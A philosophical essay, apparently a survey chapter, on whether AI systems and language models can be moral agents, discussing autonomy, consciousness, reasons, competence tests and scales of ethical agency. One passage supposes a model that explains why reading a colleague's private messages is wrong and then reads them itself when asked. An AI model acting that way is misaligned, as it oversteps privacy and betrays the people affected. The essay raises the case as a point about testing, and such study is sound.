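A newly built machine also differs from Beth because it had no earlier values to override. It is more like Ernie, a man in another of Mele's cases. Diana, who knows the laws and complete state of her deterministic universe, assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into Ernie and he will do a particular thing thirty years later. When the time comes, Ernie thinks it over, judges that it is the best thing to do, and does it. Fischer holds that Ernie can be responsible for his action but that Beth is not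 responsible for hers, because the mechanism behind her actions is no longer her own.

Gudmunsen thinks Ernie is not autonomous. He proposes that an agent doesn't act autonomously if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what it does, meaning roughly the factor most strongly and reliably connected with the result. Parents cause their children to exist, but the decision to have a child doesn't reliably lead to any particular action by the child. Designers, by contrast, build a machine to perform a certain function, and would have built it differently if they had wanted it to do something else. Gudmunsen concludes that no existing artificial system is autonomous. He suggests that engineers let artificial agents evolve, so that the causes of their behaviour lie in evolution rather than in the designers' actions. His condition for autonomy is stricter than the one he later found in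 the mainstream theories of responsibility.

A variation on Beth's case gives reason to doubt this condition. Suppose she gets her new values by passing through an electrical field that nobody created. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then be autonomous, because no other agent was involved. But she has lost the same values as when the scientists changed her, and she had no more say in it. The overriding of her own values seems to undermine her autonomy, whether or not an agent caused it. Fischer's view explains this better, and it would not count against a machine that had no earlier values.

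The other reason is that a language model learns from text that a huge number of people wrote for their own purposes, and it may pick up tendencies that its developers neither wanted nor expected. So it isn't obvious that the developers' actions are the strongest cause of everything the model does, though they might be for a program whose rules the developers wrote by hand.

Being made to have certain values therefore doesn't seem to rule out autonomy by itself, though some designs might. Chomanski, whom Gudmunsen quotes, imagines artificial servants programmed with such an overwhelming desire to serve that they could hardly choose another life, even on reflection. Parents who brought up a daughter to want only to look after them would wrong her in a similar way. In both cases, the worry is that someone has made it almost impossible for agents to revise the values they were given.

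Language models also raise a problem that Ernie doesn't, because their developers can retrain them. If the retrained model is the same agent as before, its developers may have overridden its values as the scientists overrode Beth's. If it is a new agent, its values haven't been overridden, but the agent that made last month's bookings no longer exists and can't be held responsible for them.

### Keeping designers answerable

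Johnson and Noorman also have a practical reason for reserving moral autonomy for humans. People behave differently when they expect others to hold them to account, so if we want machines to behave well, we should hold people responsible for how they design and use those machines. Johnson and Noorman consider the alternative of treating a whole sociotechnical system as the moral agent. When someone fires a gun, the system would include the gun, the shooter, the manufacturer, the seller and the policymakers. They fear that responsibility would then be "everywhere and nowhere".

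The claim about behaviour doesn't depend on any theory of free will, so Tollon's objection doesn't defeat the argument. An engineer who expects to be held responsible for faulty brakes will probably test them more carefully, and a libertarian, a compatibilist and someone who thinks nobody is ever free can all agree about that.

But it is an argument for holding designers responsible, and machines could still be responsible too. When an author tells her literary agent to lie, both share the blame. To justify reserving moral autonomy for humans, Johnson and Noorman need to add that people would hold designers less responsible if they could also blame machines. This is plausible, since companies such as Air Canada have an incentive to blame their software. However, the tribunal in Air Canada's case rejected the airline's defence without deciding whether the chatbot had free will, so there may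 be other ways to keep companies answerable.

The practical argument also cannot show that machines lack moral autonomy, because the belief that they never choose freely could be useful to everyone and still be false. If a machine did become morally autonomous, refusing to recognize this might be convenient for us but unfair to the machine. Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that the difference in status between humans and artefacts has a history and could change, so they can't treat the present boundary as permanent.

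Johnson and Noorman's reasoning could even support holding some machines responsible. If the purpose of holding people responsible is to improve their behaviour, a machine that behaved better after criticism would seem a suitable candidate. They could reply that we can improve a machine more directly by getting its engineers to change it. This is a good answer for today's machines, but it works only if the engineers have a reason to make the change, and the prospect of being blamed gives them one.

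## Whether a moral agent must be conscious and understand reasons

Suppose the travel agent program met every condition for free choice that compatibilists have proposed. It would review its own tendencies, change a booking when it learned that the customer uses a wheelchair, and remember its mistakes. Some philosophers would still say it isn't a moral agent, because it feels and understands nothing. Others would say the example makes no sense, because only something with a mind can choose.

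Himma thinks it is reasonable to believe that both of his conditions for moral agency, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, presuppose consciousness.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if being in it feels like something, as burning your hand does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, contrasts this with "access consciousness", which is having information available for memory and reasoning. A being with only access consciousness might scream, pull its hand off a hot stove and avoid the stove afterwards, but it would feel no pain. Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is narrower than phenomenal consciousness. A being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.

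### Praise, blame and shame

Himma's argument from accountability has three steps:

1. Moral agents are accountable, so it makes sense to praise, censure, reward or punish them for what they do.
2. These responses are rational only towards beings that can experience conscious states such as pride and shame.
3. Moral agents must therefore be conscious.

The second step of Himma's argument is plausible for punishment, which is supposed to be unpleasant, but his critics can contest it for blame. We blame people who died centuries ago and will never feel ashamed, and swindlers who seem incapable of shame. Himma could answer that the dead were conscious when they acted and that the swindlers have other feelings. But then the prospect of shame isn't what makes blame rational, and he needs another reason why only conscious beings can deserve it. If blaming someone means judging that she did something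 she had good reason not to do, the judgement could be true whether or not she minds being blamed.

Himma might say instead that a being without consciousness couldn't understand why it had reason not to do it. Véliz develops an argument of this kind.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologize, all without sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that we cannot coherently imagine zombies as moral agents, although we can imagine them doing good and harm, just as hurricanes do harm without being agents. She thinks algorithms are already something like moral zombies, because they are used to help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but feel nothing.

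Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral agents are answerable for what they do, so they must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about what the reason concerns and understand why it matters.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything or understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies feel neither.
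5. They are therefore not moral agents.

Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot, and it steps off when you tell it that this hurts. Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, because it has never felt pain. She doesn't require it to have felt the same pain as you. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains.

The third step is the contested one. Véliz bases it partly on David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move us to act morally and that we need passions too. Semler points out that the popular modern version of Hume's view defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. For example, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything. Véliz could reply that the teacher wants the marker because of something she has feelings about, such as her pupils. That may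 be true of teachers, but Véliz would need a further argument to show that every desire must depend on a feeling.

The step is also more plausible for some wrongs than for others. Cruelty may be hard to understand without having suffered. But a clerk who secretly alters a few votes without changing who wins hurts nobody, and it isn't obvious that someone must have felt pain to see why this is wrong.

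Véliz considers the objection that algorithms lack moral agency only because they aren't intelligent enough. She replies that psychopaths are often intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no guilt, and that some philosophers deny that they are full moral agents. Véliz accepts that psychopaths are sentient, and says that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. The example therefore suggests that intelligence isn't enough, but not that what psychopaths lack must be a feeling. They might lack concern for other people, and the dispute is over whether a being could have such concern without feeling anything.

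Véliz also wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but "can only programme it one way or another". That fairly described most software in 2021. Today someone can get a language model to change a travel plan by telling it in ordinary English that the hotel has no lift. Véliz could say that the sentence works as an instruction and not as a reason, as she says of a robot that carries people's groceries. But this reply relies entirely on the claim that nothing matters to a being without feelings, and no longer on anything we can see machines failing to do.

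### Knowing which facts matter

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl argues that computers cannot be moral agents because they don't grasp meaning. He defines information as data with meaning and holds that computers process only data.

In Stahl's example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. To judge this, we need to know whether he was saving her from a reckless skater, whether she had asked him to push her, or whether he hoped a lorry would hit her. It might also matter whether a bird had startled him or he had taken drugs. The situation contains endless further facts, and Stahl says no algorithm can decide in advance which are relevant. People can tell because they are part of the situation and have grown up among others who judge such things.

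Stahl considered the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed in 2000. In this test, an interrogator discusses morality with a person and a machine. The machine counts as a moral agent if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. Stahl thought computers were unlikely to pass in the foreseeable future because they would have to understand a language, and understanding a language means taking part in its use.

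Stahl's prediction now looks doubtful. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites several studies in which people tended to give more credit to language models' responses in moral situations than to human ones. A machine whose answers people prefer would have a good chance of passing the Moral Turing Test, although these studies didn't quite run that test. Stahl had said his argument applied only to the computers of his time, and that if a computer did pass, philosophers would still have to debate what this meant for its moral status.

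The contested premise is that a being can grasp meaning only by sharing a way of life with others, which Stahl thinks requires a body and emotions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a thought experiment that Bender and Koller used to support a related view. A highly intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict their replies, and eventually impersonates one of them. It does well until a good reply depends on connecting words to circumstances it cannot observe.

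A system can learn something about what symbols describe from the symbols alone. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. This makes it harder to say that language models process only meaningless data, though it falls well short of showing that a language model knows what it is to push someone into traffic.

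### Doing right for the right reasons

Nomy Arpaly, whom Véliz quotes, holds that people deserve moral praise for doing the right thing only when they act for the reasons that make it right. Suppose two soldiers each hold fire on an enemy who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The first does so because the man has surrendered, and the second because his own ammunition is low. Both do the right thing, but on Arpaly's view the second deserves no moral praise, because his low ammunition is not what makes it right to hold fire.

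Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this distinction in 2015 to argue against autonomous weapons. They held that even if a weapon's decisions matched or improved on those of human soldiers, it could not make them for the right reasons. Its decisions would therefore be morally deficient in at least one respect.

The second soldier worries us partly because he may shoot the next prisoner once he has more ammunition. A weapon that reliably spared everyone who surrendered would not have this fault, so any deficiency it had would never affect what it did. People may still care about that deficiency, since a prisoner might want to know that he is alive because somebody recognized him as a human being. But if the weapon spared more prisoners than human soldiers did, most prisoners would probably prefer to face it.

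The distinction also leaves open whether a machine can have the right reasons. If acting "because he has surrendered" means only that the surrender determines whether the weapon fires, a machine could do it. If it means caring about what happens to the man, the argument depends on something like Véliz's claim that only sentient beings can care.

In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even if their outputs are reliable, because doing so replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Her argument is persuasive for decisions that express an attitude towards someone, such as whether to forgive them. It is less persuasive for decisions where people mainly want the right result, such as which injured person an ambulance should reach first.

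### Acting without feeling anything

Semler doubts that today's machines are moral agents, but not because they lack consciousness. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, she argues that a being with no experiences could have four capacities that moral agency requires: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Her argument about action starts from familiar cases. Drivers sometimes press the brake without being aware of it. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Someone who intends to raise her arm may notice that the arm feels heavy, but that feeling isn't the intention.

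Semler holds that having a concept is roughly being able to use it appropriately and accurately. She adds that this may require difficult things, such as recombining concepts freely. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Similarly, if someone understands that lying to a friend is wrong and that mocking a stranger is cruel, we might expect them to be able to consider whether lying to a stranger is cruel. Semler claims that meeting such conditions wouldn't require any feelings, but she doesn't claim that existing AI systems meet them.

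All of Semler's examples concern people who are conscious most of the time. Perhaps an unfelt belief is a belief only because it belongs to someone who has experiences, just as an uncashed cheque is a cheque only because cheques can generally be cashed. Semler replies that the leading theories of belief don't mention consciousness. They identify beliefs with internal representations, with patterns of behaviour, or with states that have the right causes and effects. Her argument depends mostly on this reply. The examples of the driver and the passport won't convince a philosopher who thinks those theories have left something out.

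### Whether anyone could check

Gudmunsen discusses a different objection to the consciousness requirement, which he calls the Epistemic Challenge. According to this objection, we don't know whether other people are conscious, but we are good at telling which of them are moral agents, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency.

He considers two replies. The first is that we do know other people are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that are difficult or impossible to verify. The second seems right. Art dealers could often recognize a Vermeer long before anyone could analyse the paint, but a painting still isn't a Vermeer unless Vermeer painted it. The dealers succeeded because paintings with the features they could see were usually by Vermeer, even though they couldn't check who had painted them. Human behaviour may be connected with consciousness in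 the same way.

Gudmunsen thinks he can avoid both replies by restricting the challenge to non-humans. It is much less clear which non-humans are conscious, and he cites arguments that for some animals there may be no definite answer. This restriction weakens the first reply, but it also makes it harder to say that we are good at identifying moral agents, because there are hardly any non-humans that people agree are moral agents. We can confidently say that a wasp isn't one without knowing whether it is conscious, but this may be because it plainly lacks moral concepts. We therefore can't tell from this case whether consciousness is also required.

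Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms aren't sentient, but says she can't prove it of rocks either, and that the burden of proof is on those who think algorithms can feel. Most experts share her doubts about existing machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a 2020 survey in which about 82 per cent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned towards rejecting the view that current AI systems were conscious, while about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards accepting it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024. The median was 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100.

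If these researchers are roughly right, a consciousness requirement would exclude nearly all machines now, but perhaps not forever. It could also leave us unsure for decades which machines met it. Because that would be a serious practical problem, some philosophers have looked for a different question.

### Appearances and practices

Mark Coeckelbergh proposed in 2009 that we should focus less on whether machines really have minds and more on how they appear to us. We hold other people responsible based on how they look, talk and behave, without first inspecting their minds. He argued that if a machine appears to us in a similar way, we may ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it.

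This describes people's behavior well, but appearances are a poor standard. A manufacturer could make a robot seem more responsible by giving it a remorseful voice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that people attribute more consciousness to language models as they become familiar with them and use them more often. If appearances were the standard, a new user and an experienced one could disagree about the same model and both be right.

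Torrance (2014) calls this kind of approach "social-relational" and defends a realist alternative, on which whether a being can suffer or be satisfied is an objective fact and its moral status depends closely on this fact. Doctors once operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic because many believed that babies felt no pain, but their agreement didn't make this true. This example concerns being wronged, though, and one can be a realist about suffering while thinking that responsibility depends partly on social practice.

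In 2020, Behdadi and Munthe criticized the debate about artificial moral agents as conceptually confused and of little practical use because it had become stuck in a dispute between standard and functionalist accounts. They proposed asking instead how, and to what extent, people should include machines in practices whose participants are normally assumed to be moral agents.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients doctors should see first. The staff could decide what to expect of the program and what to let it do without first agreeing whether it is a moral agent. They might reasonably ask it to explain its decisions and expect it to respond to objections, as they would with a colleague. They might also decide that it should not sign death certificates or sit on a disciplinary panel.

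Véliz finds this approach unsatisfying. She says we ask whether machines are moral agents because the answer has practical consequences. If they are, we should presumably sue them, jail them and give them rights, and if they aren't, somebody else must take responsibility. But these practices don't have to go together. For example, we expect a seven-year-old to apologize for breaking a window without sending him to prison.

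Véliz is right, however, that we need some basis for deciding which practices to open to machines. To decide whether its program should make promises to patients, the hospital will have to ask whether the program can keep them and understands what it has promised. Under Behdadi and Munthe's proposal, we therefore still have to ask about a machine's capacities, but we can limit our questions to the capacities that a particular practice needs, which may make them easier to answer.

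### Agents that nobody can wrong

Another argument links sentience to moral agency through moral patiency. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, considers the "Organic view", according to which artificial agents based on current computing technology are unlikely to be sentient, and could be neither full moral agents nor appropriate objects of moral concern for their own sake.

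Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, reads the Organic view as holding that only moral patients can be moral agents. On this view, if machines can't be patients because they aren't sentient, they can't be agents either. Tollon replies that the view's defenders rely on an unclear notion of sentience and haven't shown that machines can't be patients. Even if they had, he adds, a moral agent need not be a patient. He thinks machines could conceivably be patients one day, but he finds a strong case that some already are, or soon will be, moral agents.

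There is no obvious contradiction in a being that can wrong others but can't be wronged. Many people think a company does wrong when it poisons a river, but few think the company itself can suffer. The comparison is imperfect because, as Semler notes, companies have conscious members.

Tollon's point defeats an argument that infers a lack of agency from a lack of patiency, but not Véliz's main argument. She too believes that every moral agent is a moral patient, but her main argument is that a being without feelings cannot act for moral reasons. This would be a problem for machines even if agency and patiency were unrelated. To answer it, Tollon needs his other arguments. Like Gudmunsen, he objects that requiring inner states raises the problem of other minds. He also claims that a machine could be responsible even if nobody could punish it, which contradicts Himma's view that accountability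 makes sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame.

### Acting wrongly and being to blame

Semler's thesis divides moral agency into two types. An entity is a *deontic* moral agent if its actions can be morally wrong. It is a *responsible* moral agent if it is also appropriate to hold it responsible for those actions, and only responsible agents are moral agents in the full sense. An adult who burns down a house does wrong and is to blame, while a gust of wind that destroys one does nothing wrong.

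In cases between these two, an agent can have one type of agency without the other. Suppose a nine-year-old reads her sister's diary aloud to the class. It seems natural to say she did something wrong, even if she was too young to appreciate how much it would hurt and we don't hold her fully responsible. If a machine could be a deontic agent without being a responsible one, it could act wrongly even though it would not be fitting to blame anyone. Semler thinks this helps explain how a genuine responsibility gap can arise.

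The distinction affects the earlier arguments in different ways:

- Himma's argument from praise and shame concerns accountability. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that *responsible* agents must be conscious. A machine that felt no shame might still act wrongly.
- Arpaly's principle about the right reasons concerns praise, so it too applies to responsible agency. The soldier who saves his ammunition deserves no praise, but he is still capable of acting wrongly.
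- Véliz's argument threatens both types if a being must be able to respond to moral reasons before its actions can be wrong. She would also reject the distinction itself, since she writes that being a moral agent "just means that one is responsible for one's moral actions".
- Stahl's argument applies to both types as well. If a machine can't tell that a push into traffic is different from a push out of danger, it seems to cause harm without acting wrongly. But his argument depends on what machines can do, so it becomes weaker as they improve.

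The dispute about consciousness therefore matters most for responsibility. Semler thinks even responsibility doesn't require consciousness, but she argues that artificial agents without it could not play certain roles in the moral community, even if they were fully responsible. One such role might be comforting the bereaved. A machine could find suitable words and be answerable for choosing them, but a widow may want to hear from somebody who knows what grief is like.

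Semler concludes that existing AI systems are neither type of moral agent. In her view, they have no mental states and so don't act intentionally, and they show only minimal moral competence. Researchers have begun to test the claim about moral competence.

### Testing language models

Moral competence requires less than moral agency does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and to produce judgements that suit the context. Competence also differs from moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers. A student who has memorized the answers to last year's ethics exam may perform well without being competent.

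Most tests have measured performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements, and warn that this may be an inadequate test of moral reasoning. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues set out a road-map for testing competence instead and identify three challenges.

The *facsimile problem* is that a model may be imitating moral reasoning it has read. Philosophers have written a great deal about whether you should ruin your shoes to rescue a child from a shallow pond, so a model's "yes" is weak evidence that it reasoned about the case. A tester could change the story so that the child is taking a supervised swimming test and will fail if anyone helps. A model that still recommends wading in has probably recognized the story without working out why the original child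 needed rescuing.

*Moral multidimensionality* means that a good decision depends on many considerations, moral and non-moral, whose importance varies with the context. A program choosing which patient a doctor should see first ought to consider how ill each patient is and how far away the doctor is, but not the order in which someone typed the patients' names. One right answer can't show that a model has considered all of these factors properly, so testers have to vary them separately and in combination.

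The third challenge is *moral pluralism*. Haas and colleagues say that it demands a new standard for AI that people with different moral views use all over the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the challenge differently, as a model's tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. These problems are separate, because a model could answer consistently from one moral view and offend many people who don't share it, or avoid offending people by answering from no settled view.

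Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with tests that look for positive signs of competence. According to UAB, the university of their co-author May, they regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for instance if a hospital used it to allocate organs. Hospitals therefore have a good reason to want such tests, whatever they think about moral agency.

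In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work for using ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally important facts, for concentrating on verdicts, and for rarely testing whether models notice that they need more information. Their own test assesses five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining what reasons those features provide, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognizing what information is missing. This is close to testing for what Stahl thought computers lacked. For example, a competent judge who is told only that a man pushed an old lady into the street should ask why he did it.

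*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' judgements with people's on a collection of detailed, real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when most people agreed with one another, but failed to reflect the range of opinion when people were divided. For example, suppose 55 out of 100 people think a man was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for a job interview. A model that condemns him 95 times out of 100 sides with the majority but doesn't reflect how evenly people are divided. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did when explaining their judgements. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap between the models and people.

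This result matters to anyone who uses a model as an adviser, but it doesn't clearly count against the model's moral competence. A person's firm views about family weddings may not reflect the distribution of public opinion, but we wouldn't usually consider her less of a moral agent for that. The study measures how well a model represents a population, not how well it judges a case.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of human baselines. This fits the worry that a model might lack stable commitments, since testers can check consistency without agreeing on the right answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that the value preferences models express can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, which is some evidence of instability. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, because a person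 can be consistently cruel.

Even excellent results on all these tests would not settle whether a model was a moral agent. Véliz's moral zombie would pass them all, since by definition it behaves exactly like a person. If she is right about sentience, no score could show that a model acts for moral reasons. If Semler is right, behaviour could provide good evidence, but it would have to include what the model does as well as what it says. Stahl made this point about the Moral Turing Test, which examines how well a machine argues about morality and reveals little about its conduct. A model may explain clearly why you shouldn't read a colleague's private messages, then read them itself when asked to find out when the colleague's flight lands.

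## Grades and profiles of agency

A language model that explains why you shouldn't read a colleague's messages, and then reads them itself, seems to meet some but not all of the requirements for moral agency. Many researchers in machine ethics therefore prefer to ask how far a machine has got towards moral agency, rather than whether it is a moral agent, and they have proposed several scales for measuring this.

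### Four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known scale has four classes. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, describes them as follows:

- *Ethical impact agents* have morally good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner to keep appointments.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have moral considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when they are close to the ground, and cash machines check that customers have enough money before paying out.
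- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify moral information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, are a fictional example.
- *Full ethical agents* also have features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is one.

The classes also have unethical counterparts. For example, a computer becomes an implicit unethical agent if a virus makes it send spam. A machine can belong to several classes at once, as a cash machine does when it has both good effects and built-in safeguards.

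Each class in the ranking has a different criterion. The lowest is about a machine's effects, the next about its designers' work, the third about its own reasoning, and the highest about what sort of being it is. An old boiler with no safety valve therefore ranks below a cash machine, even though the boiler could kill a family. Ethical impact agency, the lowest class, is close to Johnson and Noorman's causal sense of agency and just as broad.

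Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thinks full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. Some people object that ethics requires consciousness or free will. Moor replies that a chess program has neither and still plays well, because it gets the right information and processes it well. This comparison makes it plausible that a machine could reach good moral decisions. It doesn't show that the machine would be answerable for them, and Moor doesn't claim that it would be. He says we could hold such a robot causally responsible and repair it.

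### Two axes

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen grade machines on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A machine can have much more of one than the other. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little sensitivity to values. MedEthEx, a program for medical ethics, weighs moral considerations but leaves people to act on them.

As a machine's autonomy and sensitivity to values increase, it moves from what Wallach and Allen call operational morality to functional morality. A Yale Scientific article that Wallach helped with gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse to take her medication and program a response. This is operational morality, and the moral significance of the robot's actions lies entirely with its designers and users. A machine has functional morality if it can make moral judgements without direct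 instructions in situations its designers did not foresee.

According to the same article, a hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity, whereas a thermostat has the autonomy to turn on a furnace and is sensitive to temperature. But sensitivity to temperature isn't sensitivity to values, since a better thermometer wouldn't make a thermostat more moral. To become more sensitive to values, it would have to register something like the fact that the person in the room is old and frail, and that the cold could kill him.

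In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) uses a different pair of axes, intelligence and autonomy, because she wants to grade agency in general and not only moral agency. She uses "autonomy" to mean working without outside intervention. She counts a chess program as an agent, though not a moral one. It takes in the position of the pieces, works out which moves the rules permit and calculates which is most promising.

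Some people object that the programmers are really making the decisions. Misselhorn replies that the programmers can't predict or control the program's moves in a particular game, and that it plays far better than they do. Unpredictability alone doesn't make something an agent. She also requires behaviour that is directed at a goal and suited to reaching it, which excludes unpredictable things like a roulette wheel.

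Misselhorn places explicit moral agents between two kinds of action that Kant distinguished. A merchant who gives the right change only because cheating would be bad for business acts in accordance with duty, while one who gives it because it is right acts from duty. An explicit moral agent does more than the first merchant, because it recognizes the morally relevant features of a situation and responds to them. But it has no will and no inclinations to resist, so it does not act from duty in Kant's sense.

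Misselhorn also thinks that a machine's moral agency depends partly on us. Suppose a chatbot recognizes when people are in a mental crisis and offers them help. If humans died out while it was still running, she says, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent. But the chatbot would also have lost everyone it could help, which makes the example less clear than it seems. A human counsellor who was the last survivor would be in the same position, and we would say that she could still help someone if anyone were there. It isn't obvious why we shouldn't say the same about the chatbot.

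### A floor cleaner near the stairs

If explicit ethical agents are the aim of machine ethics, researchers need to be able to tell when they have built one. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, discuss a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down some stairs. Consider three ways of designing it to avoid this:

- The *stopping* cleaner switches off whenever something moves within a metre of the stairs.
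- The *scoring* cleaner gives each route a penalty, such as 1 for bumping into a chair and 1,000 for touching a child, and takes the route with the lowest total.
- The *reasoning* cleaner has a general rule against endangering people and works out what the rule requires, for instance by predicting that its noise will startle a child who is standing on the top step.

The stopping cleaner is an implicit ethical agent, and the reasoning cleaner looks like an explicit one. The scoring cleaner is hard to place. It weighs a child's safety against other things, as an explicit agent should, but it may attach no more meaning to a score of 1,000 than to a score of 1. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would call it implicit, because they hold that a machine that only maximizes numbers from a table is an implicit agent even if its calculations are perfect. They say a person who tries to apply utilitarianism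 and always gets the sums wrong may still be an explicit utilitarian. This distinction is hard to apply because the reasoning cleaner's software, at a low enough level, also runs on numbers.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues therefore reject drawing the line by examining how a machine reasons, because many machines are too complex and opaque for that, especially for regulators. They propose judging from outside. On their view, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it. A toaster that electrocutes someone, for example, has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder. A machine meets an expectation explicitly if the best theory of its behaviour is that it tends to choose ethical actions, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

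They also give formal definitions. Let *W* be the set of wrong actions open to the machine and *D* the set of actions that would show it was defective, because the manufacturer promised it wouldn't do them. They assume that every defective action is also wrong. Their definitions contain other conditions, but the main difference comes down to this:

$$\text{implicit: } D = W \qquad\qquad \text{explicit: } D \subsetneq W$$

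Every wrong action by an implicit agent is a defect, but some wrong actions by an explicit agent are not. For example, the stopping cleaner is broken if it pushes a toddler down the stairs, while the reasoning cleaner may do the same because it made a bad choice, even though it is working properly.

This captures something important, but it makes a machine's class depend on what its manufacturer promises. If the company withdraws its guarantee, pushing toddlers is no longer a defect, even though the cleaner has not changed. The other conditions should stop the cleaner from then counting as an explicit agent, since they require a machine to sort its possible actions in a way that matches our moral distinctions. But as written, they are too weak. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that a machine with no recognizable way of sorting actions counts as permitting none of them and as matching our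 judgments about which are morally equivalent. Such a machine meets the conditions trivially, so a cleaner that moved at random and came with no guarantee would be an explicit ethical agent. Their informal account excludes such a cleaner, and they describe the formal version as preliminary.

### Models trained on written principles

Some companies train language models on written principles. In one method, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a principle such as "Don't help anyone to harm a child", and rewrites it. Further training then makes answers like the rewritten one more likely. This method combines what Wallach calls "top-down" methods, which give a machine rules, with "bottom-up" ones, in which it learns from experience.

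The resulting model is arguably an implicit ethical agent, because training has built the principles into it and it can answer without the text of any principle in front of it. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, puts most current AI in this class, arguing that its moral behaviour is hard-coded as safety constraints. That description suits a filter that blocks a list of words, but it fits a language model less well, because nobody coded the model's response to a new case.

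If a nurse asks a model whether to tell a patient's sister that he has an infectious disease, the reply may point out the conflict between his privacy and her safety, include a question about whether he has agreed to tell her himself, and suggest what to do if he refuses. This is much of what Moor wanted from an explicit ethical agent, a kind of agent he described as futuristic in 2009.

He suggested testing machines by asking them to justify their decisions, since people often disagree about which decisions are right. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think justifications prove little. Different moral theories can recommend the same action, so a machine might offer a utilitarian reason for a choice it reached in some other way. This is a serious worry about language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. A better test, suggested for the travel agent program, is to change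 the relevant facts. If the model's reason is that the sister shares a house with the patient, its advice should change when we say she lives abroad.

A model that passes tests of this kind seems to be an explicit ethical agent in the sorts of case where it passes. It probably also meets the standard of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, as long as its principles predict its behaviour better than any other theory does, because no company can guarantee that a model will always follow its principles. If the company adds a filter that blocks certain answers whatever the model writes, the whole product is also an implicit agent in that respect.

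### A profile with five dimensions

A single scale of agency can give strange results when machines and living creatures have different abilities. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, build up from basic agency to autonomous agency and then moral agency. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they count a bacterium as an agent. They deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, because people set their objectives in advance. A program that repairs software therefore ranks below a bacterium. They may be right that the program has no goals of its own, but the ranking leaves out its ability to plan a repair in twenty steps, which a bacterium lacks.

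Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, deals with this by giving each system a profile with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: a system has a minimal degree of this if it keeps seeking or maintaining certain states despite disturbances, so that attributing goals to it helps us to predict what it does. A chess program qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't. A system has a high degree if it represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose.
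- *Autonomy*: a system is minimally autonomous if it can start doing something without anyone prompting it. It is highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in.
- *Efficacy*: this is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. It is low if a person supervises the system or if the system acts only in a virtual world.
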